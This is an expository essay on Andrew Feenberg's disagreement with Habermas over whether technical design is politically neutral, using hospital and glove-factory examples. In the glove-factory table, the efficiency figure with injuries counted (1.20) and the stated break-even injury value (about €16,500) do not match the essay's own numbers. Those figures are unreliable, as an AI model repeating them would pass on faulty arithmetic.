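# Andrew Feenberg's disagreement with Jürgen Habermas over technology and communicative rationality

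## Habermas on technology, systems and communication

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist. He held that modern societies need technical control of nature and complicated organizations, but also communication in which people try to understand one another. He saw a danger that control would crowd out communication. Andrew Feenberg (born 1943) is a philosopher of technology and a former student of Herbert Marcuse, the German-American philosopher whose views on technology Habermas attacked in 1968. Feenberg accepts much of Habermas's account but objects that it treats technology as neutral within its own sphere and so leaves the design of technical systems outside political criticism.

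All three men belong to the Frankfurt School, the tradition of critical theory that began at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. Habermas arrived there in 1956 as Theodor Adorno's assistant. Operations for a cleft palate and early trouble with speaking may partly explain his interest in communication, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*. He also took part in public debate for most of his life. Pensky (2026), in *Jürgen Habermas*, dates Habermas's first newspaper attack on Martin Heidegger to 1953 and his last public essay to November 2025.

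### The dispute with Marcuse

Adorno and Max Horkheimer had argued that controlling objects is already a form of domination, which makes technology itself suspect. Marcuse was more hopeful, and blamed the kind of technology that a class society builds. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he described advanced industrial society as the latest stage of "a specific historical project" that organizes nature "as the mere stuff of domination". A project is one of several courses that a society might have taken, and it serves the people who rule. Marcuse made the same case against the sociologist Max Weber, who had called capitalist management and technology rational without qualification. Marcuse replied that they are rational only where workers do not own their tools, and that this condition eventually shapes the machines as well.

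Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, reconstructs the hope that if one social order had made existing technology, another could make a different one. The new science and technology would treat nature as another subject, with its own potentialities, and would take art as their model. He illustrates this with architecture. Mies van der Rohe's buildings suggest technology as sheer power, while Frank Lloyd Wright's try to fit people into their surroundings.

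Habermas answered in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", a long 1968 essay written in Marcuse's honour. Voskuhl (2014) points out in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age* that the title had a question mark in the journal *Merkur* but not in the book. The essay is based on a distinction between two kinds of human activity, work and interaction. Work is action that follows technical rules and seeks the right means to a given end. Interaction is action in which people orient themselves by shared norms and try to reach an understanding.

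A nurse who sets an infusion pump is doing what Habermas calls work. The dose is right or wrong, which can be checked by testing the patient's blood. When the nurse, the doctor and the patient discuss whether to continue a painful treatment, they are engaged in what he calls interaction, and no measurement can settle the question.

For Habermas, technology belongs to work. He drew on the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, who saw tools as additions to the human body. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, gives the examples of eyeglasses that improve sight, hammers that add to strength and washing machines that replace washing by hand. People gradually transfer the functions of their purposive action to machines. This process responds to needs and limits that every human body has, so no class began it and no revolution would end it. Habermas therefore wrote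 that if technology is a project at all, it is a "project of the human species as a whole".

This leaves room for considerable reform. Feenberg grants that Habermas could agree that engineers should design differently, for instance out of respect for ecological limits. But Habermas denied that better design changes the kind of relation people have with nature. A wind turbine and a coal plant both draw power from nature by predicting and controlling it. On this view, hoping for a partnership with nature mistakenly applies the model of conversation to something that cannot converse.

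Habermas had a further reply to Marcuse's fear that technical reason had absorbed political choice. He argued that interaction is as permanent a part of human life as work, and that neither can replace the other, even when the balance between them is badly wrong. People with a new science would still have to decide together what to do with it. Feenberg himself later judged that Habermas came out best in this first round of the debate.

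### Technocracy

Habermas shared Marcuse's alarm about technocracy, or government by experts. In the 1960s, West Germans hotly debated what Honneth, in *The Critique of Power*, calls the "technocracy thesis", a largely conservative doctrine that endorsed the spread of scientific reason and expert rule through social life. On this view, governments face objective necessities such as economic growth and national security, and experts know how to meet them. Habermas replied that the doctrine rules out the interesting questions by definition, such as what sort of growth people want and what they want it for.

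Habermas used "practical" (*praktisch*) to describe questions of ethics, politics and the good life. The English word is misleading because it can suggest "expedient", which is almost the opposite of what he meant. Whether frail patients should spend their last weeks on the ward or at home is a practical question in his sense. A planner who turns it into a comparison of costs per bed answers it without anyone having discussed it.

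Habermas argued that modern governments spend much of their effort keeping the economy running, and that avoiding breakdowns looks like a job for specialists. This leaves citizens with little to deliberate about, so the state needs another basis for their loyalty, which scientific and technical progress provides. In this sense, technology and science become an ideology. Habermas thought it "less ideological" than its predecessors because it offers no picture of the good life. This also makes it harder to criticize than older ideologies, whose promises of justice or salvation critics could check against the facts. People who accept this outlook, which he called technocratic consciousness, judge solutions only by their efficiency and lose sight of the difference between practical and technical questions.

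### Communicative action, lifeworld and system

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas rebuilt this argument on a theory of language. Instrumental action aims at success and is judged by whether the means achieve the end. When the means are other people, whom the actor tries to influence, Habermas calls the action strategic. In communicative action, people coordinate by seeking mutual understanding, through reasons that each can accept or contest.

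Habermas argues that people can coordinate their actions through talk because speakers make claims that others can accept or reject. When a nurse says at the morning meeting that a patient ought to stay another night, she makes three claims, which Habermas calls validity claims: that something is true (the patient cannot yet manage stairs), that something is right (the ward owes the patient the bed), and that she means what she says. A colleague can reject any of them by replying that the patient climbed the stairs yesterday, that someone sicker is waiting, or that the nurse only wants to avoid the paperwork. By speaking, the nurse implicitly guarantees that she could give reasons if asked. If the others accept her claims, they act together because they agree, without bribes or threats. Communicative rationality is the kind of reason people use when they test such claims in argument free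 of coercion.

Habermas held that using language to reach understanding is basic and that strategic uses depend on it. A lie, for example, works only if the hearer takes it for an honest attempt to inform.

The people at the meeting never mention most of what they rely on. They know what a nurse is, that pain matters, and why people speak quietly near the dying. Habermas calls this background, and the areas of everyday life that depend on it, the lifeworld. Conversation draws on the lifeworld and also renews it. A trainee, for example, learns what good care is largely by hearing colleagues argue about cases and having to give her own reasons. Habermas calls this renewal symbolic reproduction, and he thought only communicative action could accomplish it in modern societies.

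A society of millions cannot settle everything by discussion. A hospital ward needs gloves, which may be made on another continent. The buyer and the factory's workers need not agree about the purposes of medicine, because a price connects what they do. Inside the hospital, a director with authority over the rota does not have to persuade each nurse to accept every shift. Habermas calls money and administrative power "media", mechanisms that coordinate action in place of discussion. The institutions that run on them, chiefly markets and administration, make up what he calls the system. Habermas recognized only these two media in his account of markets and administration, and Feenberg later proposed technology as a third.

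Habermas counted the system as an achievement because it does jobs too complex for discussion and frees people from having to reach agreement on everything. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the closing chapter of the work, he writes that the system also depends on money and power being anchored in the lifeworld by positive law. Contracts and offices can function only if people recognize them as legitimate.

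Suppose the hospital now pays the ward by the number of patients it discharges and ranks it by average length of stay. The morning meeting gets shorter, and staff ask whether the patient has passed her expected discharge date instead of whether she is ready to go home. The nurse may still object, but the decision no longer depends on her reasons, and each extra night costs her colleagues money. After a while, new staff learn the targets before they learn how to judge a patient's condition.

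This is the colonization of the lifeworld, in which money and power spread into areas of life that depend on communication. Habermas had no quarrel with the glove contract, but he objected when these media replace agreement in tasks that only agreement can perform. A hospital can buy a nurse's hours, but it cannot buy her conviction that the work is worth doing or the patient's trust in her advice, because these grow out of reasons and experiences that people accept for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, once health care is a commodity, a hospital can turn away patients who cannot pay, and its staff need feel no qualms because they see only a transaction. Habermas listed loss of meaning, alienation and crises of legitimacy among the consequences of colonization. The process is also self-defeating, since markets and administrations depend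 on the loyalties that they wear away.

Habermas traced the pressure behind colonization to crises in the system. When an economy falters, or a state cannot deliver what its citizens expect, institutions can put off open conflict by drawing on other resources, at the expense of culture and personality. On a small scale, a hospital with a budget shortfall may rely on unpaid overtime and exhaust its staff's goodwill. He stressed that money and bureaucracy act together in this process, and affect people as employees, consumers, citizens and clients of the state.

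Even benevolent measures can have this effect. According to the political theorist William Scheuerman, Habermas's model case of colonization was juridification, the spread of formal law into more and more relations. A legal right to home care protects the discharged patient, but to claim it she has to present herself as a case that fits an official category, and the official who decides may never speak to her.

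### Why there is no moral progress in relations with nature

A chart in the same work shows more exactly why Habermas rejected Marcuse's new science. It pairs each of three worlds with each of three basic attitudes that people can take towards them. A person with an objectivating attitude treats whatever is in front of her as a thing. With a norm-conformative attitude she views it in terms of obligation, and with an expressive attitude she approaches it through feeling.

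| Attitude | Objective world (things) | Social world (people) | Subjective world (feelings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivating | Cognitive-instrumental rationality | Cognitive-instrumental rationality | Excluded |
| Norm-conformative | Excluded | Moral-practical rationality | Moral-practical rationality |
| Expressive | Aesthetic-practical rationality | Excluded | Aesthetic-practical rationality |

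Following Weber, Habermas set a test for the nine combinations. A relation to the world allows rational progress only if people can separate it clearly from the others and build cumulatively on earlier results. Science, technology, law and morality pass this test, but a moral relation to nature does not. People can feel kinship with a forest, but in Habermas's view this feeling does not produce a body of knowledge that later generations could test and extend.

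Habermas's theory of morality suggests why. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in argument, and a forest cannot take part. People can still have a duty to one another to keep a forest alive, and they can argue about what protecting it requires. That argument belongs to the social world, where moral reasoning can make progress.

Habermas also uses the chart to explain what is wrong with capitalism. Capitalist societies, he argues, have let only cognitive-instrumental rationality develop fully, as science, technology, markets and administration, and have hindered moral-practical rationality. On this view, modern societies need more reason, of the kind they have neglected.

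### Limits on the system and a stronger public

Habermas's remedy therefore keeps markets and administrations but limits them. A hospital ward would still buy its gloves on the market, but staff and patients would take back decisions about care, and the wider public would decide how far payment and targets may shape a hospital's work. In a later book, Habermas wrote that "the whole program of subjecting the lifeworld to the imperatives of the market" needs scrutiny, and he named health care as one of the fields concerned.

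For Habermas, the scrutiny has to come from the public sphere, the space outside the state, the economy and the family where private people discuss matters of general concern. He published a history of the public sphere in 1962, and in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) he explained how it could influence a modern state. He also set standards for judging debates, though he did not expect any real debate to meet them perfectly. Everyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce new ones, and express needs and wishes, and no one may use coercion to prevent this.

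Discussion of this kind goes on informally, in associations and the press and among neighbours, and formally, in parliaments and courts. The informal public works as a "sounding board" for problems that officials have missed or would prefer to ignore. For example, nurses and patients' families notice early how discharge targets affect a ward. If their complaint holds up in public argument, it gains what Habermas calls communicative power, the force of an opinion people have formed by reasoning together. Legislators can then turn that opinion into law, which binds the administration that set the targets.

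## Feenberg's argument that technical design is never neutral

On Habermas's account, citizens can press legislators to change a hospital's discharge targets but have no similar reason to discuss the design of its infusion pumps, because he treats delivering the right dose as a technical matter. Feenberg thinks they do have a reason, because engineers and managers decided how many pumps one nurse can watch and whether a patient can run one at home, and those decisions affect people's work and the power some have over others.

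### Where Feenberg made the case

The last chapter of Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991) has a section called "Habermas and the Neutrality of Technology". The book is about socialism and argues that technology would develop differently if workers and other citizens controlled it. Feenberg returned to Habermas in "The Technocracy Thesis Revisited" (1994), an article on Honneth's *The Critique of Power*. His fullest statement is the 1996 article "Marcuse or Habermas", which added the concept of implementation bias and reformulated his argument within Habermas's own theory. *Questioning Technology* (1999) drew more on constructivism, which studies how social groups shape machines and scientific results.

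*Transforming Technology* (Feenberg, 2002), a revised edition of the 1991 book, dropped the section on Habermas and separated technology from science. Feenberg argued that citizens may reform technology by political means, but that scientists should reform science from within. He had in mind Trofim Lysenko, whose politically favoured genetics ended in disaster in the Soviet Union. Separating the two also protects Feenberg from Habermas's objection to Marcuse's new science.

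Fifteen years later, in *Technosystem*, Feenberg (2017) called rationality the dominant ideology and asked for criticism suited to it. He also replaced two terms that readers had misunderstood. He had used "primary instrumentalization" for detaching an object from its surroundings and reducing it to its useful properties, and "secondary instrumentalization" for fitting it into a society. Many readers took these for a technical stage followed by a social one, which would imply that the technical stage was neutral. Feenberg corrects this reading in *Critical Constructivism*, a later restatement, with the example of lumber. Building rules and standard board sizes already determine which trees loggers cut down, so no purely technical stage comes first.

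### From efficiency to politics

The 1991 book breaks the neutrality thesis into four claims. The first is that tools are neutral between the ends people use them for. The second is that they are politically neutral, so a steam turbine is equally useful under capitalism and socialism. The third is that they rely on causal knowledge, which is true everywhere, and the fourth is that the same standard of efficiency applies to them everywhere. Anyone who accepts all four will think that moral or environmental aims can limit technology, with some loss of efficiency, but cannot change what counts as good technology. Habermas holds a qualified version of the thesis, which applies only within technology's own sphere.

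Feenberg has no quarrel with the causal knowledge. He concentrates on efficiency, and takes the core of his argument from Marcuse's essay on Weber:

1. Efficiency is the ratio of outputs to inputs. The definition is the same in a capitalist economy, a communist one and an Amazonian tribe.
2. Nobody can apply the ratio without deciding what counts as an input, an output, waste or a hazard, and who may supply or acquire these things on what terms.
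3. Those decisions are social, so efficiency has a social content whenever people actually use it.
4. Technical criteria alone usually leave several workable designs, which distribute wealth and power differently. This is underdetermination.
5. The choice among those designs is therefore political as well as technical, and the finished device embodies it.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the firm that makes the hospital's gloves can choose between two production lines, each costing €8 million a year to run. The fast line makes gloves worth €12 million a year and injures 40 workers, while the slow line makes gloves worth €11.2 million and injures five. An injury costs €50,000 on average in treatment and lost wages. If the workers pay this themselves, it never appears in the firm's accounts.

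| | Fast line | Slow line |
|---|---|---|
| Value of gloves | €12.0 million | €11.2 million |
| Running cost | €8.0 million | €8.0 million |
| Efficiency, injuries left out | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Cost of injuries | €2.0 million | €0.25 million |
| Efficiency, injuries counted | 1.20 | 1.36 |

The machines are the same in both calculations. The fast line is more efficient if an injury is valued at less than about €16,500; above that, the slow line is. An engineer can estimate how many people each line will hurt, but cannot learn from the machinery how much an injury should count for or who should pay for it.

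Even when the firm pays its full costs, efficiency in the glove factory depends on a value judgement, because somebody has to set the price of an injury. An economist might reply that the first calculation was wrong and that including the full costs makes efficiency neutral again. Feenberg considers a similar reply about markets, where economists blame "market imperfections" for the gap between theory and reality. He sides with Marx, who thought such gaps essential to how capitalist markets operate. The glove factory example also undermines the idea that safety always comes at the expense of efficiency, since the slow line is the efficient choice if the law makes the firm pay for injuries.

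The fourth step is an empirical claim supported by a good deal of evidence. A review of Feenberg's *Between Reason and Experience* reports that, in case studies, new devices typically arrive in competing variants that mean different things to different groups. Later users see only the variant that won and assume its features were technically necessary. Feenberg also relies on Harry Braverman and other theorists of the labour process, who found that owners gradually redesigned machinery so that unskilled workers could replace skilled ones.

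Feenberg's argument shows that design is political wherever workable alternatives affect people differently. Such cases are common, but they do not prove that no design is ever neutral. If one infusion pump were better than its rivals on accuracy, price, safety and ease of use, a hospital could choose it without any political disagreement.

Feenberg also has to explain why Soviet factories looked so much like capitalist ones if social values shape machines. He answers that the Soviets adopted technologies and management methods from the capitalist West, and imported the values with them. In his view, engineers generally choose rationally and on good evidence, but from the designs that look workable to the people in charge. Workers with control over the same decision might have found other designs workable too.

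### Bias without prejudice

Feenberg argues that a machine can be unfair to people even if nobody involved wishes them harm. Because people usually think of bias as prejudice, he used a separate term for this, "formal bias". Kochan (2006) quotes his early definitions in *Feenberg and STS*. Formal bias means applying the same standard to everyone under conditions that unfairly favour some, whereas substantive bias means judging people by different standards when the same one ought to apply, as in racial discrimination.

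Feenberg's main example is a culturally biased test. A test that is in the majority's language, or asks about things that only the majority finds familiar, puts other candidates at a disadvantage even if the examiners mark every paper honestly. The bias lies in the relation between the test and the society around it, so a person who studied only the test and the examination room would never find it.

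A defender of neutrality could say that the test is neutral and the society is at fault. Feenberg discusses a similar thought, that it would be comical to call a rock biased towards violence because people can throw it at a passer-by. He answers, a little hesitantly, that formal systems, unlike rocks, are invented for a purpose and in a particular society. The people who wrote the test knew roughly who would take it and could have written other questions.

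Feenberg uses the term "implementation bias" for the value choices built into how a market, an administration or a device is realized. The fast glove line has an implementation bias because its design puts output ahead of protecting the workers' hands. The result is a formal bias against the workers, even if the managers wish them well.

His best-known example fits these definitions less well. He takes it from the political theorist Langdon Winner. According to Winner, the road builder Robert Moses specified overpasses on the way to Long Island that were slightly too low for buses, and so kept poor New Yorkers, who had no cars, away from the beaches. For Feenberg, the specified height contained "a racial and class bias".

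The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed this story in 1999, objecting that New York's parkways were closed to buses and other commercial traffic in any case. If so, the low bridges at most made an existing rule harder to reverse. Even in Winner's version, the exclusion depends on a planner who intended it, whereas formal bias requires no intention. The test and the assembly line illustrate formal bias better. Feenberg mentions the assembly line alongside the bridges because it builds in managers' control over workers. He adds that reversing such a bias would not make a technology neutral. Higher bridges would also reflect a preference, but people who share it are less likely to notice it.

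The two kinds of bias can be hard to tell apart in practice. On the eve of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that cold weather might damage its rubber seals, but he could not quantify his concern. Feenberg suspected that the demand for numbers served mainly to keep the launch on schedule. Kochan reads this as a charge of substantive bias and rejects it. Drawing on a study by the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, he argues that everyone in the discussion, including Boisjoly, accepted that only quantified data counted as evidence. The engineers applied this ordinary standard to everyone, and it worked against Boisjoly because he relied on experience. If Kochan is right, Feenberg overlooked a good example of his own concept of formal bias.

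### What technical norms hide

In the 1996 article, Feenberg imagines how Habermas might answer him. All principles have to be adapted to circumstances, this Habermas says, and moral principles are no exception. The fact that people apply a principle imperfectly is no reason to stop stating it in its pure form. (Kochan quotes nearly the same lines from *Questioning Technology* as Feenberg's own view, but in 1996 they belong to the imaginary Habermas.)

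Feenberg thinks the comparison fails. If a school appeals to fairness only when this helps the pupils it already favours, critics can use the principle of fairness to show that it acts unfairly. They cannot use efficiency in the same way. A new machine may raise the return on capital while making the work harder and more painful, and by the standard of efficiency nothing has gone wrong. In the glove factory, the ratio of 1.50 does not reflect the 40 injuries. The standard can reveal technical faults, such as wasted material, but not the moral content of the design.

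Managers can therefore end a discussion by citing efficiency, a move Feenberg calls a technical alibi. He thinks this also damages moral ideas, because when a society never judges its workplaces by the norms of democracy and respect for persons, its understanding of those norms becomes hollow.

The contrast is partly one of degree, since people have also often used moral principles to hide their interests. But a hypocrite's critics can win the argument by appealing to the hypocrite's own principle, while a critic of the fast glove line has to appeal to a principle outside the firm's accounts, which the managers may say is irrelevant.

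Feenberg cites the philosopher Steven Vogel, who found a related gap in Habermas's chart of attitudes and worlds. The chart omits moral progress in relations with the objective world. Vogel points out that this world contains the built environment as well as nature, and people constantly judge what they ought to build and how. There is no science of such judgements, but they can become more rational at least as readily as the aesthetic judgements that Habermas includes. Feenberg compares them to medicine, in which doctors treat the body as an object and still have obligations towards it.

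Habermas could reply that builders owe their duties to the people who use the buildings, so these duties belong to the social world. This reply would keep the chart intact but somewhat weaken the division between technical and moral questions. Fire regulations have improved over centuries as people learned from disasters, and they combine knowledge of materials with judgements about whose safety matters. If this counts as moral learning, then moral reasoning is already part of technical design.

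### Whether the charge is fair

Habermas was more aware of these problems than Feenberg's summary of him suggests. In a 1954 essay, according to Oraldi, he rejected the popular view that technology is a neutral instrument whose effects depend entirely on its users' morals. In another early essay, "Dogmatism, Reason, and Decision", he argued that science provides no basis for choosing between technologies that do the same job. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, does not help either, because it only brings in different values. This argument is very close to underdetermination, and Feenberg credits him with it.

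Even in his 1968 essay against Marcuse, Habermas wrote that social interests determine the "direction, functions, and pace" of technical progress. He added that these interests had merged with the interest in maintaining the whole social system, so they no longer came up for discussion.

*Toward a Rational Society*, the English collection that contains this essay, includes others on how citizens might bring technical power under common control. In one, Habermas rejects both rule by experts and the older idea that politicians choose the goals and experts merely find the means. He wanted politicians and experts to question each other, with the public taking part, so that people could revise their aims in light of what was technically possible and direct research towards needs they had discussed.

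Habermas's later books continue this theme. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he observed that citizens and critical professionals, more than officials, first drew attention to the risks of nuclear power and genetic engineering. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he argued against letting parents select genetic improvements for their children. He feared that a person whose traits someone else had designed might not see herself as the sole author of her life.

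So Habermas clearly did not put technology beyond politics, but Feenberg's narrower charge about design still holds. In these texts Habermas mostly discusses which technologies a society should develop, how fast, and whether people should use them. He says little about how engineers might build the same machine differently to suit managers or workers. The word "functions" in the 1968 essay could cover this, but he did not develop the point there. Feenberg notes that technology has no entry in the index of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. According to a review in *Logos*, Feenberg was still complaining in *Technosystem* that Habermas discussed coordination without language and never mentioned technology. Ednei de Genaro likewise reads the 1968 essay as making technology neutral again after Marcuse.

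Thomas McCarthy, one of Habermas's leading interpreters, offers a way to reconcile Habermas's statements. On McCarthy's reading, the historical forms of technology vary with a society's institutions, but technology's basic logic stays the same because it comes from the nature of purposive action. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg quotes this summary and calls the position essentialist. He agrees that technical action must have some constant features to be recognizable, but he objects that Habermas tries to derive a whole theory of history from them.

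### Oraldi's defence

It is unclear whether Habermas ever answered Feenberg in print. Oraldi has defended Habermas by distinguishing technique from technology, while admitting that Habermas conflated them. Technique is a procedure for reaching an end, such as a method of cooking, and concerns only how to do something. Technology consists of the things people make in particular societies, from windmills to the internet.

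By distinguishing technique from technology, Habermas can treat technique as neutral without saying the same of technology. He can still claim that technology is a project of the whole species, while allowing that narrower interests, such as profit, help shape the machines a given society builds. Oraldi also observes that Feenberg himself speaks of a "basic technical relation" found in every age, so Feenberg can hardly object to all permanent features.

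Oraldi even thinks this approach reveals something Feenberg misses. Feenberg looks for politics in the interests of particular groups, but some technologies are political because of needs that all human beings share. Oraldi's example is weapons, since a person who aims one, in any age, has to divide people into friends and enemies.

Feenberg could accept much of this and still object to the idea of neutral technique. The glove firm's method of calculating efficiency is a technique in Oraldi's sense because it is a procedure for comparing two production lines. It left out the injuries before anyone had built a machine. Feenberg holds that technical disciplines similarly carry values from earlier times in methods where those values are no longer explicit. If he is right, bias enters procedures as well as products, despite Oraldi's distinction. Oraldi also concedes that Habermas did little to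 dispel the myth of neutrality, so this defence works better for a revised version of Habermas's theory than for the published one.

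## Bringing technical design into public argument

In the second half of the 1996 article, Feenberg revises Habermas's theory. He keeps the distinction between system and lifeworld but counts technology among the media of the system. He also wants people to criticize how those media are designed as well as where they operate. His later work describes how the public can take part in that criticism.

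### Technology as a third medium

Habermas took the idea of a medium from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who had started with money and looked for other things that work like it. Habermas thought that only power resembled money closely enough. Money and power both replace discussion with a very simple code, in which a buyer accepts or refuses a price and an employee obeys or disobeys an order.

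Feenberg argues that technology also coordinates people's actions with little discussion. A transport system organizes large numbers of people who need only follow the rules and the map. In a well-designed factory, the layout of the equipment makes the workers' jobs fit together with little talk. He adds that nobody in management theory believes pay and rules are enough to coordinate a workplace.

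Habermas had drawn up a chart of the features that make money and power media. Feenberg added technology to it and found a parallel for each feature. He discusses three:

| | Money | Power | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value it generates | Utility | Effectiveness | Productivity |
| Claim it makes | Exchange value | Binding decisions | Prescriptions |
| What backs it | Gold | Enforcement | Natural consequences of error |

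As Feenberg remarks, gold was already out of date, and money really depends on people's confidence. Better equipment makes people more productive, and it also gives whoever chooses it some command over the people who use it. Feenberg considers this command a distinct kind of authority that resembles political power but cannot be reduced to it.

Feenberg borrows the term "prescriptions" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour for the rules of action that come with a device. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump rejects any dose above a limit that a pharmacist entered months ago. The nurse and the pharmacist coordinate their actions without ever speaking. The nurse operates the pump correctly or incorrectly, and a mistake may harm the patient. She is not obeying an order or making a purchase.

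Feenberg considers the objection that money and power are social conventions, whereas technology acts on nature and so saves physical effort, not the effort of reaching agreement. He replies that it saves both. Technology also communicates. A lock signals a legal obligation, a large desk signals its owner's status, and a computer program conveys its designer's idea of the problem it addresses. Administrators also use knowledge of cause and effect to control people, so such knowledge does not distinguish technology from power.

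The desk is a weak example because it can show someone's rank without coordinating anybody. The factory and the transport system support Feenberg better. Unlike a contract or an office, however, a device can direct people's actions even if they do not recognize it as legitimate. A nurse who thinks the pump's limit is wrong still cannot exceed it, whereas money becomes worthless when people stop believing in it. This important difference between technology and the other media weakens the analogy, but it also gives the public more reason to discuss devices, since rejecting their legitimacy has so little effect.

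Two Scandinavian colleagues, Torben Hviid Nielsen and Thomas Krogh, suggested another objection, that technology is too entangled with money, power and everyday life to be separated from them. They thought it was better understood as the means by which markets and administrations enter the lifeworld. Feenberg answers that money and power are just as entangled with each other, since each can be used to obtain the other, yet Habermas still distinguishes them as ideal types. Which medium enters traditional life first also varies. In most accounts of Japanese and Russian modernization, for example, state power opened the way for markets and technology.

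Feenberg's best evidence is Habermas's treatment of law, which properly regulates business but can do damage in family life and welfare. If law can both serve the system and intrude on the lifeworld, such entanglement is no reason to exclude technology as a medium. The reply shows that Habermas could accept technology as a separate medium without changing his standards, though it does not prove that technology must be one.

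Feenberg reserves the term "medium" for complex activities that depend on semi-automatic devices and some form of management. He excludes handicraft and techniques that people personally control.

### Where technology belongs and whom it serves

If technology is treated as a medium like money and power, people can object to its spread as Habermas objected to theirs. Feenberg's example is infant formula. In the 1930s and 1940s, doctors campaigned against breastfeeding in the mistaken belief that formula was healthier. According to Feenberg, this unnecessarily complicated infant care and opened huge markets. In countries without clean water, formula spread diarrhoea among babies. They then needed medical treatment, so technology intruded further on their care.

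Here Feenberg is working at the first level of his two-level critique, where he asks whether a medium belongs in an area of life at all. The example is persuasive about the campaign but less so about the product, which also feeds babies whose mothers cannot breastfeed or have to be away. The diarrhoea came from mixing the powder with unsafe water, so part of the trouble was that the product suited some households and endangered others. Feenberg allows for such mixed cases, writing that technology is sometimes overextended, sometimes politically biased and sometimes both.

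Feenberg criticizes the assembly line for its design. It can't be faulted for crossing a boundary, because it operates in a factory, where Habermas agrees that technical control belongs. Feenberg argues that the machinery that let owners replace skilled workers also set the pace of work and took over knowledge that craftsmen had held. Such machinery gets work out of people who have no stake in the firm's success and leaves them less able to contest how the firm runs. At the second level of his critique, Feenberg therefore asks whose interests a medium's design serves, even where the medium is in its proper place.

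Habermas's theory supplies only the first level because he describes the system by contrast with communication. He can say that money, power or technology has replaced a discussion that people needed to have. But he took his idea of technical reason from Weber and has no concept of implementation bias, so he cannot compare two factories and call one unjustly designed. He could still condemn how the workers are treated on moral grounds, but he would be judging the effects of a technique he had accepted as neutral.

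Feenberg found that Habermas had come close to a second level of criticism in his later writing on law. Habermas distinguished moral norms, which hold for everyone, from legal norms, which also express the way of life of a particular people. Citizens can therefore criticize a law for the way of life it expresses as well as for regulating something it should leave alone. Feenberg wanted to treat technology similarly. Citizens would limit the system and also "layer" it with demands from public debate about the good life.

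### Whether system and lifeworld still differ

This revision may damage the theory it is meant to repair. Habermas objects when technical reason invades areas of life that depend on communication. If factories and machines are full of values too, it is harder to distinguish technical reason from the areas it is said to invade. Feenberg connects this worry with Honneth's criticism that Habermas wrongly identified system and lifeworld with actual institutions, such as the market and the family respectively. Honneth argued that both institutions mix calculation, obligation and feeling, so the distinction between system and lifeworld is only a tool of analysis.

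Feenberg replies that markets, bureaucracies and technologies still predominate in some institutions and personal relations and communication in others, and he thinks no one can make sense of modernization without this difference. But he gives up the idea that the system is neutral. He cites the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who showed that Habermas's abstract categories hide the different roles of men and women in both the economy and the home. Feenberg says theorists who overlook this pay too much attention to colonization and too little to the oppression of women.

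Values also work differently in the two spheres. Family members express their values and may have to justify them, whereas in a factory, designers build values into equipment that guides people who may never have heard the reasons. Latour calls this "delegation", and Feenberg extends the term to markets and laws.

The answer preserves the complaint about colonization, which does not depend on the system being free of values. When discharge targets replace a nurse's judgement, she loses her say even if the targets are fair. But the answer also makes the difference between system and lifeworld a matter of degree. A hospital ward is a workplace with budgets and machines, and also a place where people talk about pain and death. Its staff cannot work out from the theory alone how much technology is too much, so they have to argue about it.

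### Why debate may leave design alone

Public argument may never address how machines are designed. If a hospital owns only pumps that need a trained nurse, staff at the morning meeting will discuss which patients can manage without a pump. They may all speak freely and sincerely, but nobody will suggest sending a patient home with a pump, because the equipment makes that impossible. Habermas's standards for debate allow anyone to question any assertion, but people seldom think of a pump as an assertion they could question.

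Feenberg writes that no amount of debate can make much difference where the distribution of power rests on a technology that forms "the unquestioned horizon of discussion". He thought Habermas was more alert to this in his earlier book *Knowledge and Human Interests*, which dealt with systematically distorted communication, than in *The Theory of Communicative Action*. But the claim holds only while the technology goes unquestioned. Once someone at the meeting asks why there are no home pumps, the ordinary rules of argument apply. Feenberg's later account of democratic change depends on people being able to ask such questions.

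Efforts to open technical design to public argument face an obstacle that Feenberg calls operational autonomy, the freedom of managers to make technical choices without answering to those affected. He developed the idea from Marx, who observed that large-scale cooperation needs a coordinator. A capitalist in that role can also impose machines that strengthen and prolong his control. Workers could instead choose their own coordinator, or skilled staff could keep considerable independence and a formal right to advise. In most firms, however, shareholders and boards leave technical decisions to managers as long as the firm meets its financial targets.

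Feenberg thinks public institutions increasingly follow the same pattern. Schools used to rely on teachers to judge how well pupils were learning. Once test scores and rankings define success, administrators can run a school without consulting the teachers much. Hospital managers can likewise use discharge targets to compare wards without asking nurses about any patient.

### How a grievance becomes a specification

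In Feenberg's account, the public usually intervenes over a specific problem with a technology already in use. Elections seldom deal with technical questions, and the people a technology connects may live in many electoral districts. They form what he calls a latent public, which becomes active after a scandal or breakdown and responds with lawsuits, boycotts or demonstrations.

His main example is the lead in the drinking water of Flint, Michigan. A state-appointed emergency manager was running the city when it changed its water supply in 2014. Residents could tell something was wrong from the water's strange colour and smell, but they needed a test to detect the most dangerous part of the problem, because lead in water is invisible and has no smell. A scientist who was helping them tested the water and found lead.

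After that, in Feenberg's account, lead had two meanings. In the scientist's test, it was an element with a certain atomic weight. For the residents, it was an invader that threatened their children's growing brains, and a symptom of racial discrimination. Their language mixed a chemical term with ideas about how children ought to develop. Chemistry provides no reason to prefer a healthy child to a poisoned one, but everyday language does not separate facts from values so strictly.

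Residents and engineers both understand words such as "health" and "security", which makes possible what Feenberg calls translation. Residents first use scientific terms to explain what is wrong. Experts then turn the complaint into specifications, such as a maximum level of lead or a treatment that stops pipes from corroding. In 2018, Michigan went further and ordered its water utilities to replace their lead service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the mains.

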